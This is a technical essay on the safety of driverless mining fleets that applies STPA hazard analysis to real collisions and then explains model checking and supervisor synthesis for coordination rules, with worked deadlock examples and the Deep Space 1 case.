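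People make the same mistake without software. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes supervisors in a light vehicle who saw an empty haul truck leave a single-lane controlled area and assumed they could enter, though another truck could still have been inside. On their way out, they met a loaded truck, which pushed their vehicle about 40 metres back down a recently watered ramp. The driver stopped only when they reached him by radio.

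Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, report that in every comparison made, it found all the scenarios that the traditional methods found and many more, at lower cost. They cite presentations at STPA workshops, where failures are less likely to appear. Outside users are positive but more measured. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), from the robotaxi company, finds that STPA may be better at spotting dangerous interactions, but lists it alongside fault trees and FMEA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a system. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though that judgement was made in hindsight.

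A mine that uses STPA should plan for its limits. STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so it can't show whether a hazard will occur once a week or once a century. It also covers only the controllers and vehicles that analysts include in the diagram.

### The dozer at Wilpinjong

Any method can look better in hindsight, so a fair test of STPA on a past accident is whether its questions would have led analysts to the hazard using only what the mine knew beforehand. A collision at Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales, allows such a test because the NSW Resources Regulator published a full account, *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019).

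On 27 May 2019, three semi-autonomous dozers were pushing rock and soil, each along its own strip of ground, or slot. A trainee operated all three from a trailer while an experienced colleague instructed. A manned 120-tonne excavator was working behind the slots at the foot of the rock face. A damaged boom sensor had disabled its position-reporting system, and it had never carried the system the dozers used. The dozers' controls did not receive the excavator's position, and the operator could not see where it was.

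A windrow, a ridge of loose earth, should have separated the excavator from the dozers. The excavator's driver had seen one behind slot 16 at the start of the shift, but by the afternoon it was gone. After lunch, he and the dozer operators discussed the work ahead but didn't go through each dozer's position. He thought all three had moved south.

At about 1.40 pm, the excavator driver drove past the end of the windrow into slot 16 while a dozer was reversing up it. The dozer operator had been watching a second dozer and had just switched to the third to find out why it had stopped pushing. The reversing dozer shoved the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways, then hit it several more times as it continued towards its programmed coordinates. It stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, only because its tracks were slipping, which the control system treats as a fault. The driver had tried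 to call for help, but other radio traffic blocked the channel. He was unhurt.

An analyst using STPA would have asked when the command "reverse to the start of the slot" is dangerous. It is dangerous when someone is in the slot, so the analyst would then have asked how the dozer or its operator would find out. At Wilpinjong, they had no reliable way. Even a working boom sensor might not have helped much, because that system raised an alarm only when a vehicle crossed the edge of the whole working zone, about 300 metres by 135, and the excavator stayed inside the zone throughout the shift. The operator was also supervising three dozers and could not watch them all closely at once.

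But the mine had already identified the hazard. Its risk assessment listed collision avoidance as a possible control, and the mine rejected it as not reasonably practicable. After the accident, the mine installed a system that gives an alert when a dozer comes within 25 metres of the excavator and stops the dozer at 20 metres. A better hazard analysis would therefore not have been enough, but it could have made the rejection harder to defend by showing that the driver's life depended on a ridge of earth and a conversation.

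The new arrangement needs its own analysis. The mine no longer needs windrows inside the zone, so separation now depends mainly on satellite positions and software. Workers also carry a device that can stop every dozer within 400 metres. An override suspends a proximity stop for 30 seconds so the operator can recover a dozer. Even at 3 kilometres an hour, a dozer would travel 25 metres in that time, more than the radius of the stop boundary. In STPA's terms, the override is a new command that is dangerous if it lasts too long.

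### Rain at Jimblebar

Two driverless trucks collided on a wet haul road at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia at about 11 pm on 16 March 2019, according to *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash*. The state's director of mine safety, quoted in AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, said an empty truck had lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. The empty truck was moving at about 14 kilometres an hour and the loaded one at 27, and nobody was hurt. BHP had applied no speed restriction because the storm came suddenly.

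The braking distance on a level road shows what rain does to a spacing rule. If v is the speed, µ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration of gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), then

d = v²/(2µg).

At 27 kilometres an hour (v = 7.5 metres a second), the truck needs about 6 metres to stop if the friction coefficient µ is 0.5, and about 29 metres if it is 0.1. Both friction values are illustrative, as the accounts of the accident give no measurements.

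Suppose the mine requires 20 metres between a moving truck and whatever is in front of it. If the controller takes one second to react, the truck travels 7.5 metres before it starts to brake, and it stops within a total of about 13 metres on the better surface and 36 on the slippery one. Even if the software enforces the 20-metre rule perfectly, trucks can still collide on the slippery surface. To stop within 20 metres there, they would have to slow to about 19 kilometres an hour.

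Slopes make this much worse. On a descent of 1 metre in 10, gravity pulls the truck forward as strongly as a friction coefficient of 0.1 can hold it back, so braking would not slow it at all. No spacing rule helps there, so the only safe instruction is to keep trucks off the ramp.

The rule also fails when a truck slides sideways. Traffic software usually treats opposite lanes as separate, so it lets two trucks pass each other without making either truck's movement depend on the other's. At Jimblebar, the empty truck crossed into the other's path, and a longer gap to the truck in front would not have prevented this.

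In an STPA table, this accident belongs under the "slow" command, in the row for commands not given. The analyst would ask who gives that command when it rains and how they learn that the road has become slippery. Procedures for restricting speed existed, but someone had to apply them in time. According to Mining Technology, the state's code of practice contained only a general statement about suspending operations "during adverse weather".

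In a better design, the trucks would measure wheel slip. The first truck to slip would report it, and the supervisory system would lower the speed limit for every truck nearby without waiting for a person. The trucks would have to slow down gently, because sudden braking on a slippery road can start a skid.

### A junction that existed only on the map

The collision between a driverless truck and a manned water cart, mentioned earlier in the discussion of map changes, happened during a night shift. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the control room operator directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and the loop existed in the control system, but there were no signs or markings on the ground, and nobody had told the drivers what the new road was for. The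 truck detected the cart coming the other way but, at about 40 kilometres an hour, could not stop in time.

The dangerous command here came before the turn, when somebody released the new road for use. STPA's question about timing fits this command well, because releasing a road is dangerous if the people who drive there don't yet know about it.

We can find a gap in the imaginary mine's rules by asking the same question. Each map change needs a surveyor, a second approver and a version check on every truck. All three steps could succeed while the grader's driver knew nothing about the new junction, because they ensure that the trucks and the server have the same map but not that the map matches the ground. The mine should release a junction only after someone has marked it and reported back from the site. A truck turning across a lane should also need permission for that lane, and any manned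 vehicle there should count as occupying it.

### Incidents since 2024

More recent accidents are a weaker test of the method because little about them is public. Reuters' *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* (2025) reports that a union at BHP's Escondida copper mine in Chile said a driverless truck had hit a shovel on 25 August 2025 and another had overturned a week earlier. BHP placed one of the two incidents in March. It said that nobody had been exposed to danger in the shovel collision, which it was still investigating. Neither side gave a cause, so it is unclear whether the truck had the wrong position for the shovel, lost traction or did something else.

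NSW Resources Regulator's *Haul truck collides with excavator* describes an incident with manned machines that can be compared with Wilpinjong. At Mt Arthur North coal mine on 20 February 2025, a haul truck reversed towards an excavator before the two operators had established communication, and struck the side of the excavator's cabin. Manned machines evidently have this hazard too. Having a driver in the cab adds a chance of noticing the other machine, but it didn't prevent this collision.

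Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Aspectos Humanos de la Automatización y Nuevas Tecnologías en Minería* that more than ten years of driverless truck use in open-pit mines has demonstrably reduced the risk of collisions. The accidents therefore do not show that driverless trucks are more dangerous overall. However, there is little public evidence about what causes the accidents. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), a doctoral thesis from Curtin University, is by its own account the first evaluation of its kind, and it appeared twelve years after driverless haulage began.

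Regulators have turned past experience into checklists. NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) lists five critical controls against collisions involving autonomous equipment: the layout of operating areas, separation, proximity detection and collision avoidance, fit-for-purpose autonomous systems, and effective isolation of energy. The second and third directly address the Wilpinjong accident. None mentions slippery roads or the release of new roads, so a mine that relied only on this list could easily miss the hazards behind the other two accidents.

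### One fault, many machines

The storm at Jimblebar could have affected every truck there within minutes. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that affects many machines at once or disables several protections together. Such failures undermine a calculation that safety engineers often rely on.

Suppose the permission rules wrongly admit a second truck once in 10,000 grants, and obstacle detection fails once in 1,000 encounters. If the two failures are independent, they coincide once in 10 million grants. Now suppose one in ten of the permission failures comes from a cause that also disables obstacle detection, such as a bad map that tells the truck to ignore objects in a certain area. Both then fail together about once in 100,000 grants, a hundred times as often. Improving the obstacle detector would hardly change this figure, so the mine would have to remove the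 shared cause.

Leveson and Thomas give a real case from aviation. A battery manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, yet two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. In one of the aircraft, fans and valves should have cleared the smoke, but the battery fault also shut down the unit that powered the fans and valves.

Machines can also cause trouble together when each goes to its safe state. In another of the handbook's examples, a rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When ferries carried the cars with their engines off, the devices disabled them, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks cleared the decks. At the imaginary mine, a corrupt map could stop all 40 trucks wherever they were, including any on the ramp that a rescue crew would need.

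Recovering from such a stop can be the most dangerous part. In the Western Australian near miss with two stopped trucks, the fault was in a single communications trailer. DMIRS explains that the two trucks were only waiting at the protective bubbles the system projects around vehicles that lose contact, but staff thought every driverless truck in the area had lost contact and could not resume work. To make the area safe, staff deactivated the neighbouring vehicles one by one. When they deactivated the last, its bubble disappeared, and the two trucks sounded their horns and resumed their previous commands. One of the operators who had come to board them got into a cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

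Nobody had ordered either truck to start. The hold ended as a side effect of a different command, which an analyst would miss by examining only "start" and "restart". STPA users should also ask which holds each command releases. The regulator found that the trucks were only in an "exception" mode and had not been suspended. A stop that protects people should therefore end only when someone deliberately ends it.

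### Old and false positions

All of the permission rules depend on positions, and a position starts to age as soon as a truck sends it. At 40 kilometres an hour, a report that is 5 seconds old can be wrong by 56 metres. If e is the measurement error, v the truck's top speed and t the age of the report, the truck may be anywhere within

r = e + v·t

of its reported position. The software should release a section only when this whole range lies outside it.

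When a truck goes silent, the end of its section limits r, but the grader has no such limit. After two minutes of silence at 20 kilometres an hour, the grader could be 667 metres from its last reported position, so the software may have to close several roads because of one faulty radio. Mine operators will be tempted to assume that the grader hasn't moved since its last report, which is cheaper and usually true.

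A vehicle that sends no reports, like the excavator at Wilpinjong, is even harder to handle. Software that counts only the vehicles it has a record of will treat that vehicle's location as empty. The site therefore has to refuse entry to any vehicle without a working transmitter and take a vehicle out of the zone when its transmitter fails.

Position errors can be hard to notice when every machine has the same one. High-precision satellite positioning commonly uses a base station at a surveyed point, which sends corrections to every machine. If someone knocks the station's mast and puts it back 3 metres to the east without resurveying it, every truck's reported position shifts by 3 metres. The calculated distances between trucks remain correct, so comparing the trucks' positions with one another doesn't reveal the error. But a truck that drives 3 metres off its line may go over the edge of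 the dump. To catch the error, a truck has to check its position against something independent of the base station, such as a fixed marker that its own sensors can measure.

### An intruder in the central system

Anyone who gains control of the supervisory system can send commands to every machine it supervises. The Global Mining Guidelines Group white paper lists sabotage by competitors or states as a risk and recommends a separate analysis for cybersecurity. That analysis takes different skills, so a separate team makes sense. But both teams should work from one list of commands, because an intruder would cause harm with the same commands that a fault could produce.

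At the imaginary mine, an intruder could grant the ramp to two trucks, send out a false map, cancel a speed limit during rain or report an area clear while a mechanic was in it. STPA's table already contains these cases, but the causes are new, and probabilities calculated for chance faults no longer apply. Two faults that coincide by chance once in 10 million grants can coincide on the first attempt if someone arranges them. An intruder can also falsify the feedback, so the human supervisor sees an empty ramp and normal speeds while the trucks approach each other.

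The mine deliberately makes it easy to order a truck to stop, but an intruder could use this to halt the fleet repeatedly until staff began to ignore or bypass the stops. On a wet ramp, a sudden stop order to every truck could also cause the skids that the speed limit was meant to prevent. The mine should keep stops easy to order but let each truck's controller set how hard the truck brakes, based on the surface beneath it.

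To cause a collision, an intruder at the centre also has to get past the trucks' own checks and obstacle detection. At the blind bend, these give enough protection only at the lower speed limit.

Remote software updates can remove this protection on every truck. If the central server can install software on the trucks, an intruder can switch off the obstacle detection and then send the bad orders. The mine could require a technician to approve each update at the truck, which might take a day or two for 40 trucks. Or it could accept only updates signed with a key that the supplier keeps off the mine's network. That is quicker, but it makes the supplier's key a new common cause of failure for every mine that runs the same trucks.

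## Proving that the coordination rules are correct

The hazard analysis produced a list of requirements for the imaginary mine's permission rules, such as never letting two vehicles onto the ramp at once. Running the fleet for a month to test the rules could miss a violation, because requests from 40 trucks can reach the server in more orders than any trial will cover, and a fault may appear in only one of those orders. Model checking covers every order, but only for a simplified model of the mine. A program called a model checker searches every state the model can reach and reports any violation of a stated property.

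### From a requirement to a formula

A model consists of states and the moves between them. Each state records what matters at one instant, such as which truck holds the ramp. Engineers write requirements in temporal logic, a language for formulas about sequences of states. *Modelling and Verification of Multiple UAV Mission Using SMV* (Sirigineedi, Tsourdos and colleagues, 2010) uses a version called CTL, in which each operator has two letters. The first letter is A for every possible future or E for at least one. The second is G for all states from now on, F for some state sooner or later, or X for the next state.

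The requirement that no two trucks ever hold the ramp together becomes, for every pair of trucks i and j,

AG not (holds(i) and holds(j)).

This is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. The requirement that every waiting truck eventually passes is a liveness property, meaning that something wanted eventually happens:

AG (waits(i) → AF holds(i)).

In words, whenever truck i is waiting, every possible future leads to a state in which it holds the ramp.

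The mine needs both formulas. Software that grants no requests satisfies only the first, and software that grants every request immediately satisfies only the second.

Robots with only a safety guarantee do get stuck in practice. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, studied controllers that provably prevent collisions. Each controller steers its robot towards its goal as directly as it can while keeping a minimum distance from the others. In an experiment, three small robots stopped short of their goals and stayed there until someone intervened, because any move towards a goal would have broken the distance rule. Two robots that meet head-on, with their goals on the same straight line, get stuck no matter how aggressively an engineer tunes either of them.

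### Two trucks, one ramp and one bay

A model small enough to check by hand contains Trucks 12 and 30, the ramp to Shovel 4, and the crusher's single bay. Each truck waits at the shovel with a full load, climbs the ramp, tips the load in the bay, drives back down, and repeats the cycle. The shovel has room for both trucks. In this model, a rockfall has blocked the lay-by at the top, so the bay opens straight onto the ramp.

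The software starts with two rules. It grants the ramp if no truck is on it, and the bay if no truck is in it. A truck keeps its current place until it gets the next one. Each truck has four possible places, which makes 16 combinations, and the trucks can reach nine of them.

| State | Truck 12 | Truck 30 | Next states under the first rules | Next states under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
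| 1 | At the shovel | At the shovel | 2 or 6 | 2 or 6 |
| 2 | Climbing | At the shovel | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | In the bay | At the shovel | 4 or 5 | 4 |
| 4 | Descending | At the shovel | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | In the bay | Climbing | None | Out of reach |
| 6 | At the shovel | Climbing | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | At the shovel | In the bay | 8 or 9 | 8 |
| 8 | At the shovel | Descending | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | Climbing | In the bay | None | Out of reach |

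The safety property holds, since no row has both trucks on the ramp. But no state can follow state 5 or state 9. In state 5, Truck 30 holds the ramp with a full load and needs the bay, while Truck 12 is empty, holds the bay and needs the ramp. A model checker would report this deadlock and the path to it (1, 2, 3, 5). Engineers call such a path a counterexample and use it to see where to change the rule.

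The new rule grants the ramp to a loaded truck only when the bay is free. In state 3 the bay is occupied, so Truck 30 has to stay at the shovel, and the trucks can no longer reach state 5. Seven states remain, and each has a successor.

*Cooperation of Multiple Autonomous Robots and Analysis of Their Swarm Behavior* (2019) gives the usual formula for the absence of deadlock, AG EX true, which means that every reachable state has a next state. This formula would be too weak for the full mine, because there is still always a next state if Trucks 12 and 30 block each other while the other 38 keep working. The paper calls this a partial deadlock and notes that popular model checkers do not check for it automatically. The mine's engineers would have to write a formula for each truck, such as AG EF (Truck 12 is at the shovel).

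Even the seven-state model fails the liveness property. The trucks can repeat states 1, 2, 3 and 4 forever, with Truck 12 taking the ramp each time and Truck 30 never leaving the shovel. The same paper describes a similar case in which four robots patrol a ring of rooms and a fifth never finds a gap to enter. At the mine, a queue that lets the truck that asked first go first fixes the problem. State 1 splits into two, one for each order of asking, and the resulting eight states form a single loop in which the trucks alternate. Both properties now hold, provided that a truck on the ramp eventually leaves it. Without that assumption, every rule would fail, because a truck could break down on the ramp and never leave.

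The rule still has a flaw that cannot appear with only two trucks. Suppose Truck 7 is heading to the crusher from Shovel 1 by another road. The software finds the bay free and grants Truck 30 the ramp. While Truck 30 climbs, Truck 7 enters the bay and dumps its load, and dispatch sends it down the ramp to Shovel 4. Each truck now blocks the other, so the deadlock returns. The software therefore has to reserve the bay for Truck 30 when it grants the ramp, not just check that the bay is free.

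Sahin and Ozay (2020), in *From Drinking Philosophers to Wandering Robots*, generalize this solution. They treat shared patches of floor like the bottles in the drinking philosophers problem, a standard puzzle about processes that need several shared resources at once. Before entering a run of shared patches, a robot must acquire all of them, up to the next patch that no other robot uses, so that it can always drive on to a place where it blocks nobody.

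Sahin and Ozay call this version conservative because robots wait for floor space that is empty. If the climb takes 4 minutes and tipping takes 2, every load from Shovel 4 would keep the crusher bay reserved for 6 minutes instead of 2. It would be better to clear the lay-by and keep it for loaded trucks. A truck could then reserve the ramp and the lay-by for the climb, and request the bay when it reached the lay-by.

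### Models with clocks

The formulas so far concern only the order of events. Some rules depend on how long things take, and an engineer who checks such a rule using a model without clocks will get false alarms.

Suppose the server cancels Truck 12's grant and the truck's confirmation gets lost. The ramp could stay closed for a long time, so an engineer proposes reopening it 10 seconds after the grant if the latest position report still shows Truck 12 outside the ramp. Trucks ignore grants more than 5 seconds old and need at most 3 seconds to cross the line onto the ramp. Position reports are never more than 2 seconds old.

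In a model without clocks, the old grant can take effect at any later time, so the checker finds a case with two trucks on the ramp. In a timed model, a truck that acts on the grant has crossed the line by second 8, and the report that the server reads at second 10 dates from second 8 or later. The proposal is therefore safe, but it has no timing margin. If Truck 12's clock runs one second behind the server's, the truck may accept a grant that is 6 seconds old and cross at second 9, after a report from second 8 has shown it off the ramp.

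Timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, are an established way to build such models. The model checker UPPAAL can search them. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell et al., 2019) lists several uses of timed automata with robots, including one in which small robots transport goods around a mapped area.

### Computing the rule from its specification

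In the ramp example, a person wrote a rule, found a fault and wrote a better one. Supervisor synthesis instead computes the rule from the requirements. Ramadge and Wonham, who founded the theory, describe it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989).

They divide the events in a system into two kinds. A supervisor can prevent controllable events, such as a truck entering the ramp. It has to put up with uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown. Let L be the set of all event sequences that are physically possible, K the set that the requirements allow, and U the set of uncontrollable events. Write K* for the sequences in K together with all their beginnings. A supervisor can hold the system to K only if

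K*U ∩ L ⊆ K*.

This condition means that if an uncontrollable event can follow the start of an allowed sequence, the result must also be allowed. When K fails the condition, K still has a largest part that meets it, though that part may be empty. Enforcing that part gives the least restrictive supervisor.

For a model with finitely many states, the program computes the supervisor by repeatedly deleting states. It first deletes the states that break a requirement and those from which the system can't return to a chosen home state. It then deletes any state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted one, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The supervisor blocks every controllable event that leads from a remaining state to a deleted one.

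If state 1 is home in the table above, states 5 and 9 have no way back to it, so the program deletes them. The moves into those states are ramp entries, which the supervisor can prevent, so it blocks ramp entry in states 3 and 7. This is the rule the engineer found by hand.

The program gives a different answer if Truck 30 has a driver who can enter the ramp without permission. It must remove state 3, because the driver could change it to state 5 at any time. It must also remove state 2, because the driver could meet Truck 12 on the ramp. The resulting supervisor keeps Truck 12 at the shovel forever. This is correct but useless, and the mine's engineers can conclude that they need a way to stop the driver, such as a barrier.

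Ramadge and Wonham use the example of a cat and a mouse in a five-room maze, and suggest the animals could stand for vehicles in an automated factory. The supervisor can close every door but one. It has to keep the animals from being in the same room and always leave them a way back to where they began. The two animals can be placed in 25 ways, but the computed supervisor needs only two states.

The guarantee about getting home means that the system can always still complete its task, but not that it will. Ramadge and Wonham call such a system nonblocking. Feng, Cai and Wonham (2009), in *A structural approach to the nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, point out that engineers can express deadlock freedom and many other properties as nonblocking. The loop in which Truck 30 waits forever counts as nonblocking because the software could let Truck 30 through at any time,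 so the mine would still have to add the queue.

Computing time grows only moderately with the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of machines. Synthesising one small supervisor per requirement takes much less computation, but two supervisors that are each nonblocking can block when they run together. The mine's first two rules, "one truck on the ramp" and "one truck in the bay", were each harmless alone but blocked when combined. Su, van Schuppen and Rooda write that synthesising a nonblocking supervisor for a large system is "never easy, if still possible", and they propose simplifying the parts before combining them.

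Ramadge and Wonham warn that a single best supervisor may no longer exist once a model includes communication delays or simultaneous events, both of which occur in a mine.

### Planning paths that do not collide

Permissions determine whether a truck may take its next step, whereas multi-agent path finding plans every machine's steps in advance. *Where Paths Collide* (2025) describes the standard form of the problem, in which a map consists of points and the links between them, and each machine has a start and usually a goal. At every time step, a machine moves along a link or waits. Two machines collide if they occupy the same point at the same time, or if they swap places by crossing the same link in opposite directions. A planner that checked only the points would miss a swap, because the two machines are at different points both before and after it.

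*Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019) lists further conflicts that a planner may forbid. In a following conflict, one machine enters a point that another left in the previous step. In a cycle conflict, several machines in a ring each move into the next one's place. Some planners allow following so that machines can move in convoy. The mine should forbid it, because the rear of a 14-metre truck may still be in a section that its front has left. Forbidding following also rules out cycles and swaps.

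A planner can also account for a machine's size directly. In *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025), the planner checks whether the robots' actual shapes overlap at every point and halfway along every link. This works if the links are short enough that two robots can't touch between the places it checks.

A collision-free plan is safe only while every vehicle keeps to the timetable. Suppose Truck 12 is due to clear a junction at step 8 and Truck 30 is due to enter it at step 9. If Truck 12 climbs too slowly, they collide. Fleets can avoid this by following the planned order at each junction and ignoring the planned times, so that Truck 30 waits for Truck 12 however late Truck 12 is. Sahin and Ozay object that a fixed order lets one slow robot hold up the whole fleet, and their method changes the priorities as the robots move.

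*From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (2026) combines a path planner with an execution layer that tolerates delays, for fleets that mix small vehicles with forklifts. The paper reports continuous operation in industrial settings without collisions or deadlocks, and throughput more than 30% higher. This is strong practical evidence, but it covers only the sequences of events that occurred. *OpenRing* (2026) aims to prevent deadlocks during execution on floors with one-way lanes, whichever planner is used. The imaginary mine also separates execution from planning, because its trucks need permissions whichever program plans their routes.

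### Five robots in Timed Rebeca

*Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) applies model checking to robots that have size and speed and run real software. It models five robots that had to cross one another's paths. ROS 2 is widely used software that lets the programs in a robot exchange messages. Timed Rebeca is a modelling language in which separate actors communicate only by messages. Its time commands let a modeller make an actor spend time on a task, delay a message or set when it expires.

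The model has one actor for each robot and one for a map server. The server computes paths, tracks positions and supplies simulated laser scans. It issues no permissions, so each robot decides for itself whether to drive, wait, back off or request a new path. This is the design from the ramp discussion in which machines avoid collisions on their own.

A model checker needs a finite number of states, so the researchers divided the floor into a grid of 50 by 50 cells, each 25.5 centimetres wide. Robots turn in steps of 45 degrees and move from cell to cell. The model works out how long each move takes from the robot's speed and jumps straight to the end of it, while the simulation updates positions every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Three conditions connect this coarse picture to continuous movement:

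- A cell must be narrower than the robot's length divided by √2, or two robots could collide between steps without the model registering it. The robots are 40 centimetres long, which gives a limit of 28 centimetres.
- The distance at which a robot stops for an obstacle, 30 centimetres, must exceed the width of a cell.
- Crossing a cell must take more than twice the time between laser scans. With a scan every 100 milliseconds, this limits the speed to 0.255/0.2 = 1.275 metres a second.

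Trinh and colleagues checked that the robots never collide or deadlock, that no robot fails too many times to find a new route, and that all robots reach their destinations. The last check is weaker than its description, "Eventually, all robots reach their destinations", because it is written with EF, which requires arrival in at least one possible run. A mine operator would want AF, which requires arrival in every run. The checks for deadlock and repeated rerouting partly make up for the weaker check because they rule out the main ways a robot could fail to arrive.

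The researchers report results for six combinations of speeds, waiting times and scan rates. Three passed after the checker explored between 15,747 and 20,554 states, which took about half a second in one case. The other three led to collisions, which the checker found within 6,816 states. The researchers then ran the ROS 2 program five times with each combination. All 15 runs of the approved combinations succeeded, and 10 of the 15 runs of the rejected ones failed.

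Those five passes show how testing can mislead. With one of the rejected combinations, three of five runs went well, so a tester who tried it once would more likely than not have approved it. In that combination, all five robots had the same waiting time and the same speed, which was well below the limit, and they tended to arrive at crossings together. A combination can meet the three conditions, which make the model match the robots, and still be unsafe.

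The researchers wrote the model and the program, and compared them, by hand. They checked that the two had the same components, exchanged the same information, used the same algorithms and produced the same paths and outcomes. When the simulation showed a collision that the model had missed, they made the model more detailed. When they improved the program, they copied the change back into the model. They acknowledge that this amounts to spot checks and want future tools to generate both from one description. The program also simulated its own laser scans and no physical robot took part, so the comparison would miss any error that both versions shared in how they treat sensors or braking.

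The method did not scale far. With ten robots on a larger grid, but with paths confined to a 50 by 50 area, the checker explored 434,615 states, more than 20 times as many as for five robots. Longer paths or more robots used up the laptop's 16 gigabytes of memory. The researchers attribute this to storing each robot's whole path in every state. A better encoding or a bigger computer would help, but neither would come close to making it possible to check 40 trucks in this much detail.

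### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

An older comparison of model checking with testing comes from NASA's Remote Agent, a program that controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft without step-by-step commands from the ground. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues used a model checker called SPIN to check part of the program in 1997, while it was still in development.

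The part they examined manages tasks that might interfere with one another, such as one that turns a camera on and another that turns it off. A task has to lock a property of the spacecraft before changing it. The team reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a model of 500 lines and checked two requirements. Every task must release its locks before it ends. And if a locked property breaks, the tasks that depend on it must eventually be told:

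[] (property_broken → <> tasks_informed).

Here [] means "always" and <> means "eventually", so the formula has the same shape as the mine's rule for waiting trucks.

Using SPIN, the team found five errors, one of which affected only efficiency. Another was in a program that slept until something changed. Before sleeping, the program checked whether any change had arrived while it was busy. If a change arrived after the check but before the sleep, the program slept through it. The team suggested making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing could interrupt.

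The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999. By the next morning it had stopped carrying out commands because two parts of the program were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same gap between checking and sleeping, but in a different part of the program, written after the 1997 check. More than 300 hours of system testing on the ground had not revealed it.

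Havelund and colleagues then set themselves a test. One group, knowing only that the failure involved communication between two components, picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code on a Friday afternoon. Another group, which had not been told where the error might be, had a model of the deadlock by Sunday morning. The exercise was not entirely blind, since members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997, but it shows that the method could have found the fault before launch if anyone had applied it to the new code.

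The imaginary mine could easily have this fault. Suppose the permission server goes to sleep when it checks its queue and finds it empty. Suppose also that each check leaves a gap of 1 millisecond in which the server can miss a request. With 2,000 checks a day, the gaps add up to 2 seconds. If 2,000 requests arrive at random times each day, about 0.05 a day will fall into a gap, or one every three weeks. Each time, a truck would wait at the ramp for a reply that never comes. A two-day trial would have less than a one in ten chance of revealing the fault, whereas a model checker would search this order of events along with the others.

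### Forty trucks

If each of 40 trucks can be in any of 20 zones, there are 20^40 placements, or about 10^52. A computer checking a billion per second would need around 10^43 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. This count leaves out loads, messages and the queue.

Symmetry reduces the number a great deal. If the trucks are interchangeable, only the number of trucks in each zone matters, and the count falls to

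C(59, 19) ≈ 1.4 × 10^15.

The same computer could go through these in about 16 days, if it could store them. But the symmetry holds only while the trucks are alike. Recording whether each one is loaded or empty raises the count again, to about 5 × 10^22.

Abstraction shrinks the model further by leaving out details that don't affect the property being checked. To prove that two trucks never hold the ramp at the same time, an engineer can model two arbitrary trucks, the ramp's record and a source of unpredictable requests that stands for the other 38 trucks, whose positions elsewhere in the mine don't matter. Trinh and colleagues define an abstraction as sound if every property of interest that holds in the simple model also holds in the detailed one. A sound abstraction can still raise false alarms if it allows behaviour that can't happen in the real system, while an abstraction that leaves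 out real behaviour can hide a collision.

The Remote Agent team made most of its abstractions informally and admits that it may have missed errors as a result. In its 1999 model, for example, a counter of events went 0, 1, 2 and back to 0 to keep the number of states small. Three events in quick succession would therefore look like none. The team later built a tool that replaced such counters with true-or-false comparisons and checked each replacement automatically.

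The third remedy is to divide the mine into parts and prove the rules correct for each junction separately. The parts need borders where trucks can wait without blocking anyone, or the separate proofs will not combine. *Cooperation of Multiple Autonomous Robots and Analysis of Their Swarm Behavior* splits long routes at rooms that can hold several robots, for a similar reason. The mine's lay-bys and shovel areas could serve the same purpose. Dispatch would have to respect their capacity, because a proof that assumes room for two trucks at Shovel 4 no longer holds if the optimiser sends five.

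### What the proof takes for granted

The safety formula for the ramp only describes permissions, so to conclude that the trucks themselves are safe, an engineer has to assume that the map and the position reports are right and that every truck stops inside the sections it holds. Rain like that at Jimblebar can prevent a truck from stopping inside its sections.

Studies differ most in their assumptions about messages. Sirigineedi and colleagues, who modelled a team of drones searching an area, assumed instant and noiseless communication over any distance. This keeps a first model simple, but no mine radio works that way. The permission scheme tolerates lost messages better than most schemes because a truck stops if it has no new permission. A lost message can therefore break only the liveness property, but one that arrives late or carries a false position can break the safety property.

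Engineers should therefore write down each assumption as something the mine can measure, such as a braking distance or the age of a report, and have a runtime monitor check it. When a measurement goes out of range, the proof no longer covers the fleet, and the trucks should slow down or stop. Engineers can also prove in advance how the fleet should behave around a faulty machine, which is the purpose of the dead zones in *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (2026).

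### Proof compared with testing

Luckcuck and colleagues conclude from their survey that testing and simulation alone are insufficient for autonomous robots. The evidence on coordination rules supports this conclusion. The Remote Agent deadlock went undetected through 300 hours of tests, and the settings that Trinh and colleagues rejected often passed testing. Both faults depended on the exact order of events, which a tester can't easily control. A counterexample also shows the engineer the sequence that leads to the failure, whereas a failed test may be hard to repeat.

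The main argument against proof is that a proof covers only a model of the system. Testing uses the real trucks, radio and program, so it can expose a worn brake or a wrong map that nobody thought to include in the model. A proof can also establish the wrong property. For example, the faulty rule that released the ramp too early behind Truck 30 would have passed a model checker.

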